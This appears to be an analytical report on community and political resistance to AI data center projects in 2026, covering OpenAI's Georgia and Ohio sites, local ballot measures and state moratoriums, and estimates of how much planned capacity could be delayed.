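OpenAI held an open house in Effingham County on July 23, less than 36 hours after the project became public, according to AJC's *Hot topic cool reception residents denounce proposed OpenAI data center* (2026). The newspaper had asked ChatGPT how people in a mostly rural Georgia county might react to a data center, and it answered "a mix of enthusiasm and concern." AJC wrote that the chatbot was right about the concern.

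AJC estimated that several hundred people attended the open house. The Current GA's *OpenAI data center project sparks outrage among Effingham County residents* (2026) put the crowd at nearly 1,000, most of them angry, and described more than three hours with "more shouting than listening." Those complaining ranged from 79-year-old Baptists to liberal high school students with blue hair, and worried about the environment and their electricity bills. OpenAI had planned the evening as a listening session and said in its announcement that comments would help shape a Georgia Community Compact. This made the open house the first formal consultation for the local version of the promises OpenAI later made nationally.

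Residents were still angry in late August, when protesters stood outside the county offices on a Saturday while commissioners heard from the public. Their concerns were power, water, noise, transparency and the prospect of more data centers, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center* (2026). The table gives the main answer so far to each concern.

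| Concern | Answer so far | From |
|---|---|---|
| Power | OpenAI will pay for its service and equipment, and Georgia Power can cut its supply at peak times | OpenAI |
| Water | Closed-loop cooling | OpenAI |
| Noise | A longer earth bank and strip of planting beside the site | OpenAI, after pressure from the county |
| Transparency | A yearly public audit by an independent firm | OpenAI |
| More data centers | A possible moratorium, and a possible rule that each new proposal needs a public review | County |

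An audit answers only part of the complaint about transparency. Residents will be able to see how OpenAI behaves from now on, but much of the anger is about the months before July, when officials negotiated in secret. The county's proposed review rule comes closer to addressing that anger, but it would apply only to future developers. OpenAI's site met the existing zoning standards, so the county never had to hold a public review of whether it belonged there.

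Some of the most determined opponents live in Belmont Glen, a subdivision across the street from the 1,400-acre site. Two of them, Raymond Carver and Elizabeth Fisher, were fighting the project by September, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI Data Center concerns subdivision residents* (2026). Opponents have also filed three lawsuits. Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* that the latest, filed the week before the commission's November 17 meeting, alleges conspiracy and racketeering.

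Effingham County commissioners were due to vote on OpenAI's preliminary site plan on election day. Roger Burdette, whose district includes the site, said he needed clearer assurances about noise and safety, and the commission postponed the vote for two weeks, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). Two days after that meeting, OpenAI published the compact, which promises independent noise studies.

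Burdette got more concrete changes. By November 17, OpenAI had extended a 20-foot berm (a bank of earth) and a planted buffer, both meant to dampen the sound, and had rearranged the site from four buildings to six without adding floor space. Burdette said the new plan left him "much more at ease," and the commission approved it. OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway, but Van Brimmer reported that officials had pushed it to go beyond the county's design standards. By delaying a vote, a commissioner can get a plan changed before construction instead of waiting for a noise study to show that the finished site is too loud.

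None of this satisfied the people in the room, who shouted "shame, shame." Barbara Crowder, 89, told the commissioners, "I hate to leave this legacy for my family," and called the approval a sin. The commission also postponed the proposed moratorium until January, saying it wanted to hear from the county's cities and towns and let its lawyers refine the wording. The rule on public reviews could not come to a vote before December 3.

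Van Brimmer judged that few of the opponents' attacks were having an effect. That is fair if the aim is to stop the project, since workers are already preparing the site and construction should begin in early 2027. The opponents have had more effect on the design, and the project still has to pass a third, more detailed review. They have also had an effect outside the county, where several other places along Georgia's coast passed moratoriums after OpenAI's announcement.

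Burdette told the crowd that he often hears from constituents who support OpenAI. "It's not just you," he said. He cited the free school meals and a tax agreement that should let the county reduce, and perhaps end, its property tax on owner-occupied homes. County leaders made a similar case in July and also said the project could bring up to 1,000 permanent jobs, the Statesboro Herald reported. OpenAI's agreement with the development authority commits the company to 400.

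His remarks are about as close as anyone in Effingham has come to endorsing what OpenAI offers in the compact, because the school meals are one of the company's main examples of community investment. But the tax savings, which matter more to many households, come from the county's own deal with OpenAI, and the compact doesn't commit the company to similar deals with other counties.

It's hard to say what most people in Effingham think. Angry people are more likely to go to meetings, and nobody else can check how many calls Burdette gets. Opponents ran a write-in candidate for the county commission on November 3, who received almost 1,000 votes. A write-in vote takes some effort, so that figure probably understates the opposition, but it doesn't establish a majority. National polls suggest that a majority could be opposed, though they asked about a data center in general and didn't mention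 a tax cut or school lunches. The county's November ballot had two tax questions and none about data centers.

### Pike County, Ohio

The compact doesn't cover the Pike County project, though OpenAI has promised residents a separate Ohio Community Compact. Both the county and the companies were still consulting people in November, so the county is a useful place to see how consultation goes before a final deal.

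On November 18 the county commissioners approved a term sheet, a nonbinding summary of the proposed deal. Six days later they held a public comment session in Waverly, the county seat. Residents packed the room and spoke for more than three and a half hours, at three minutes each, according to *Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026), an article for the local outlet J News Network. They talked about contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, water, noise, their homes and letters from people wanting to buy their property.

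Most of that list would be familiar in any town with a data center proposal, but the contamination is specific to this place. The site is at and around the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium. Vina Colley, who recorded the meeting, has campaigned about the plant's contamination for more than forty years. People who believe a federal project poisoned their land have a reason to distrust the next big project officials recommend.

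OpenAI describes the federal part of the site as "remediated," meaning that the government has cleaned it up. That description doesn't cover the land under residents' own houses, which is what worries some of them. OpenAI's national list of commitments doesn't address old contamination, so these residents would have to get a commitment on it added to the Ohio compact or to the county's agreement with SB Energy.

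John Oberle, a lawyer representing the county, opened the meeting by saying that "nothing has been decided." He said that negotiations with the company had begun in July, that more than 28,000 postcards had gone out to homes, and that there had been 25 open houses. Oberle also gave the scale of the proposal:

- power plants with a capacity of 10 GW;
- up to 17 data centers;
- 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers.

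Pike County has about 27,000 residents, and at the peak there could be as many construction workers. Oberle conceded that there would be "some disruption." Tradespeople and landlords could do very well for several years. But the influx would put heavy pressure on rents, roads and the hospital, and people who like living in a quiet county have a strong reason to object.

On paper, this consultation was much better than Effingham's. Residents saw draft terms before anyone signed a final agreement, whereas Effingham's development authority approved OpenAI's tax break the evening before the announcement. Even so, the room in Waverly was full. Early consultation evidently doesn't make people agree to a project, but it does leave them something to bargain over. The county was still negotiating the public benefits on November 29, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area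 Massive Data Center Development* (2026).

SB Energy had already cut the project's proposed area by half in its permit application after concerns about cultural sites, as Forster (2026) reported in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*. As with the berm in Effingham, the developer made the change while it needed an approval.

The federal government firmly supports the Southern Ohio data center project. Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh visited Cincinnati in October to promote it and a $33 billion investment in energy for the region, according to Steffen (2026), *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*.

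The Pike County project was already officially named the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus before OpenAI proposed using the word "campus" for all its sites. The name plainly hasn't won residents over, though one packed meeting can't show how they would have reacted to a different one.

### Saline Township, Michigan

The dispute over the Saline Township data center began before the compact, in September 2025, when the township board voted against rezoning farmland for the project after residents spoke against it. The developer, Related Digital, and local landowners then sued, according to Truthout's *Michigan governor joins AI CEOs at ceremony for controversial data center*. The lawsuit led to a settlement, and the data center is now going ahead under its terms.

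Governor Gretchen Whitmer has called the data center "the largest economic project in Michigan history." She appeared with the companies' leaders at a ceremony for the project and drew criticism on social media, partly because critics regard Oracle as an ally of President Trump. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Detroit News that he hoped the data center could be "an example for the world." A photograph in Sataua's article shows protesters still rallying against it on July 30.

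Residents of Saline had already done most of what OpenAI now says it wants from a host community. They turned up early and told their elected officials what they thought, and the township board responded by voting no. OpenAI has promised to listen to residents at its future sites, but it hasn't said what it would do if another township board voted no.

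## Will the votes slow the building of data centers?

The votes will probably not slow construction much before 2028. The November measures affected only a small share of what companies plan to build, and most of the data centers due in 2027 were already under construction. The bigger risk to construction comes from officials who won office the same day, above all in Texas, where the incoming governor has promised to halt new approvals until the legislature acts. The votes may also make data centers more expensive or push them to other places, but it is too early to see much of that in companies' plans.

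### Which projects did the measures stop?

The table lists projects that the press or campaigners linked to a November measure. The sizes in megawatts for Hubbard and Trenton come from Gioino.

| Place | Project | Size or cost | Effect of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbard, Ohio | Proposed data center | 300 MW | Stopped, according to the mayor |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Proposed Amazon campus | $2 billion | Blocked, unless it stays under 25 MW |
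| Trenton, Ohio | Possible 18-building Amazon campus | Unknown | Blocked |
| Trenton, Ohio | Amazon data center under construction | 250 MW | Probably none |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Proposed data center | $6 billion | Lost its rezoning |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Proposed data center with its own gas plant | 150 MW | Probably blocked |
| Ashville, Ohio | EdgeConneX campus under construction | Unknown | Lost the agreed terms for its talks with the village |
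| Grove City, Ohio | Proposed Headwaters campus | Unknown | May need a citywide vote |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Data center on the former General Motors site | 800 MW | None, since the project was already off |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Applied Digital data center under construction | Unknown | None |

Estimating how much power the blocked projects would draw takes some guesswork. At Janesville's planned cost of $10 million per megawatt, Wilmington's data center would draw about 600 MW and Sunbury's about 200 MW. If Amazon's four buildings near Trenton account for the 250 MW, 18 similar buildings would draw about 1,100 MW. Hubbard and Upper Sandusky bring the total to about 2.4 GW. If Wilmington's and Sunbury's data centers instead had the much lower cost per megawatt of the Port Washington campus, the total would be about 3.4 GW.

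The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 GW of data center capacity in 2028 alone (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). The blocked projects come to 4–6% of that, and some might never have opened anyway. The 4–6% estimate excludes Ashville, Grove City and any towns that developers quietly ruled out.

In September, SemiAnalysis found that earlier local restrictions covered about 20 GW of planned capacity, but it thought only 1.5 GW faced a delay. Most of the other projects already had legal protection or wouldn't need the affected approval until the pause had ended. Most of the November measures are bans with no end date, so a developer blocked by one has to change the law or find another site.

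Courts could still undo some of the bans. A developer who has already spent money in Ohio may sue, as Related Digital did in Saline Township.

A state legislature could also try to override local bans. In Ohio, where most of the new bans are, the election made that harder. Bonatesta reported that Republicans lost their supermajority in the Ohio House. Without it, they would probably need some Democratic votes to get such a law past a veto by the new Democratic governor.

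### The December votes

On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a $6.6 billion data center that Serverfarm is already building, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). Counting this vote for the developer, voters have favored limits on 46 of the year's 49 measures.

According to McCauley, the company will lease the property and make agreed payments in place of property tax, as in Effingham County. In a typical deal of this kind, the company's rent repays the investors who bought the bonds. The $55 billion limit is more than eight times the project's announced cost, perhaps so that it can also cover the computers that tenants will install and later replace.

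The city council passed the ordinances in July, and opponents then gathered 425 signatures against each. Platt (2026) reported in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* that people began to oppose the project only after the developers had started clearing trees. Even a no vote might have made the data center more expensive without stopping it.

Voters have favored the developer's side this year only in Clarksville and Harwood, and a data center was already under construction in each. That supports the idea that timing matters, though Ashville's voters rejected their village's terms with EdgeConneX after construction had begun there too.

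Mandan, North Dakota, votes on December 15 and will be a better test, because Stark Power hasn't started building its proposed data center there and still needs the city's approval. The project would cost $3.4 billion, and more than 700 residents signed the petition that forced the election, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). The measure would ban data centers that draw 25 MW or more in the city and the surrounding land it controls. It counts the combined demand of multiple data centers, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a campus into smaller ones. If Mandan passes the ban, Harwood's result will seem to have more to do with timing than with anything particular to North Dakota.

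Hollis, Maine, votes on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium. The draft originally covered data centers of 25,000 square feet or more. On November 4, the day after the election, the town's select board lowered the threshold to 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house.

### What can the new governor of Texas do?

Texas has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, won its governorship after promising an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature puts "real protections" in place, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). She shared one complaint with the towns that voted, that "the people have no say."

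Hinojosa has named several things she wants in the law:

- a voice for communities in decisions about data centers;
- protection for household electricity bills;
- an end to tax incentives for data centers;
- skilled, licensed union labor on the projects;
- no NDAs.

Texas already has a partial freeze in place. On August 3, under Governor Greg Abbott, the state began an audit of the projects waiting to connect to the grid. On September 21, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air and water permits, stopped issuing them to data centers. That also holds up projects whose developers had planned to build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, because those plants need air permits.

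Abbott's freeze shows that a governor can stop a lot of construction without a new law. Hinojosa could probably keep it going just by not lifting it. But she will inherit commissioners whom Abbott appointed, and a Texas governor can't simply dismiss a predecessor's appointees. A developer with all its permits and a grid connection can keep building in the meantime. Hinojosa would also need the legislature for the parts of her program that repeal a tax exemption and write new rules for electricity bills into law.

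Democrats won the Texas House, but Bonatesta's list of chambers that changed hands doesn't include the Texas Senate, so Hinojosa will need Republican votes for any bill. She may well get some, since a Republican governor imposed the current freeze. The parties will agree more easily on water studies and grid costs than on union labor. Republican senators could also pass a weak bill and leave her to decide whether it counts as "real protections."

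The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. Barkin and colleagues worked out how long the freeze would last in different cases:

| When approvals resume | Length of the freeze from September 21 |
|---|---|
| Soon after the grid audit, in December | About three months |
| At the end of the legislative session | About eight months |
| When new laws take effect, in late summer | Close to a year |

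The legislature could shorten the moratorium by reaching a deal early. It could also adjourn without passing anything, and its next regular session isn't until 2029. Hinojosa would then have to call a special session, give up the moratorium, or try to keep it going much longer than anyone has planned for.

Abbott could still lift the freeze before leaving office in January. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs the state's grid, aims to file its audit report on December 10, and a state review of water use also has to finish. Regulators would then have to approve each permit separately, so few developers are likely to get one before Hinojosa takes over.

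### Conditions or a halt in other states?

*Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026) reports that Democrats took governorships from Republicans in states with 37% of the country's planned data center capacity. Not all of the winners want to stop construction. SemiAnalysis found that nine of the 20 nominees in ten large data center states wanted a pause and the other 11 wanted conditions, with the parties about evenly split.

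Conditions such as paying for a substation, changing the cooling system or negotiating with the town cost money and take time, but a company that meets them can build. During a pause, a company that still needs a permit can't get one, no matter how much it spends.

**Ohio's** new governor will probably at least try to pause construction, because both candidates supported a pause. The Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, had promised to stop construction until the legislature acted. Republicans still hold a majority in the Ohio House, so the new governor will have to bargain with them to pass any law.

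**Oregon** has gone further than Ohio. It stopped allowing data centers on state land, and on October 9 it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027. Both candidates for governor also favored a pause.

**Georgia**'s new governor favors restrictions but hadn't decided by the day after the election what form they should take. The state's elected utility commission, not the governor, regulates contracts such as OpenAI's with Georgia Power. OpenAI already has a tax deal and a preliminary site plan for its site in Effingham County. A pause on new approvals might affect the site's later permits, but it would probably be a bigger problem for developers at an earlier stage.

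Virginia is one reason to expect conditions on new data centers rather than a halt. It has the most data centers of any state, and residents have complained about them for years. Yet Democrat Abigail Spanberger, who won the governorship in 2025, campaigned on making data centers pay their own way rather than on shutting out new ones. Some of Virginia's counties, Loudoun above all, rely on data centers for a large part of their tax revenue and would have to raise other taxes or cut services if the industry shrank. But Virginia may be a poor guide to places like Pike County, Ohio, which have little of that revenue yet and so less to lose by refusing data centers.

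The building trades unions give Democratic governors another reason not to halt projects like Pike County's for years. The unions usually support Democrats, and their members build data centers, so a long halt would take a great deal of work away from an ally. Hinojosa's own program also depends on continued construction, since its rule that data centers must hire union labor benefits the unions only if companies keep building them.

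This argument is weaker for short pauses. A union whose members are busy on existing sites can put up with an eight-month freeze, especially if the law that follows guarantees them the jobs.

### How much of the capacity planned for 2028 is at risk?

The day after the election, Curi (2026) reported in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* that nearly two-thirds of the data center capacity due in 2028 could face delays. Curi didn't say who made the estimate or how, but credited SemiAnalysis with a related figure, that Texas accounts for 41% of new US capacity in 2028.

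SemiAnalysis itself put Texas at close to 30%. The 41% is most likely a share of the 43.5 GW in the 13 states its article focuses on, rather than of the national total of 62.2 GW. 41% of 43.5 GW is about 18 GW, or 29% of the national total.

The two-thirds figure may have the same problem. Two-thirds of 43.5 GW is 29 GW, which is less than half of the national total. It is also close to SemiAnalysis's pre-election estimate that about 30 GW would be exposed if candidates who wanted a pause won in every state that had such a candidate. So Curi's figure probably came from SemiAnalysis's numbers, and "nearly half" would describe them better.

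Even that assumed a clean sweep. If the less restrictive candidate had won everywhere, SemiAnalysis estimated that 5.7 GW would still be exposed, mainly in Ohio and Oregon. Adding Texas's 18 GW gives about 24 GW, or 38% of the 2028 total. The exposed share is therefore probably between 38% and 48%, depending on what the other new governors do.

Much of the exposed capacity, meaning capacity that might need a frozen permit, won't be late. If the 18 GW in Texas were due evenly over 2028 and every project slipped by the extra five to nine months that SemiAnalysis expects from a moratorium under Hinojosa, 7.5 to 13.5 GW would open in 2029 instead of 2028. That is 12–22% of the national total. It is close to a worst case for Texas, because some projects already have permits and others have slack in their schedules. Curi reported that most political analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction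 permanently.

The energy analytics firm Orennia gives a much bigger number, estimating that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk after the midterms, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is three times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028, and more than the summer peak of the entire PJM grid. Developers request far more power than they end up using, so a good part of the 191 GW would probably never have been built, regardless of who was governor.

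The forecast for 2027 is less open to dispute. SemiAnalysis expects 33.8 GW in the 20 largest states that year, and companies had already started building about three-quarters of it by November 1.

It will be hard to tell how much of any later delay the voters caused, because a campus that opens late in 2029 may have been waiting for a transformer as well as a permit. A record of nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, according to the research firm Sightline, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline and SemiAnalysis may count differently, but going from 6 GW to 62 GW in three years would strain any industry. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) described shortages of skilled labor and equipment that threatened even projects backed by big technology companies.

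### Did the election raise the price of building?

Gioino argued in Fortune that voters hadn't stopped the AI buildout and had only "put a new price tag on it." The argument is based on an idea from mining and energy, the "social license", which is the continuing consent of the people who live near a project. A company has to earn that consent by leaving them better off, or at least no worse off. If it loses their consent, it can expect stalled permits and lawsuits.

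This argument doesn't hold for towns with bans, such as Hubbard and Sunbury. It is more convincing for the country as a whole, because a company that can't build in one town can usually pay more to build in another.

Delay probably costs developers more than the benefits they offer towns. A hypothetical developer that has spent $2 billion on land and equipment, financed at 8% a year, would lose $120 million in a nine-month freeze, before counting lost revenue. That is more than the $80 million OpenAI has pledged in Effingham County. On those figures, a company would gladly pay for school meals and sound walls if they got it a permit nine months sooner. This also suggests that towns have been asking for too little.

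The announcements since November 3 mostly fit Gioino's view. The Hubbard project appears to be dead, but Google announced its Wyoming data center two days after the election, and OpenAI got its site plan approved in Effingham County after agreeing to more protection against noise. Google must have chosen Wyoming well before the vote, so its announcement isn't evidence that companies are moving to friendlier states. The firms that track canceled projects won't have fourth-quarter figures until 2027, and those will be a much better test than these few announcements.

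Current spending plans can't show the effect of the votes either, because the companies made them before the election. In August the five largest companies were on course to spend more than $750 billion in 2026, 67% more than the year before (VandeHei, 2026, *The data center era that's reshaping America*). If they expect the new governors to slow them down, their budgets for 2027 and 2028 should reflect that.

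OpenAI says it won't cut back. In her CNBC interview on November 6, Sarah Friar said that the midterms made her think about "how do we keep investing to meet that customer demand", and that this would "continue to mean that we raise capital", Landymore reported. There is no reason to doubt that OpenAI intends to keep funding construction, though a finance chief who is about to ask investors for money would be unlikely to tell them that voters had changed the plan. OpenAI also rents most of its capacity, so its schedule depends on whether landlords such as SB Energy can get permits and loans. The freeze could apply to the power plants that SB Energy planned for Milam County, Texas, if they don't have their permits yet.

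A slowdown could also hurt some of the people who voted for it, because utilities have already begun building power plants and lines for data centers that may open late or never. Where contracts don't make the data center companies cover those costs, other customers would pay them through their bills.
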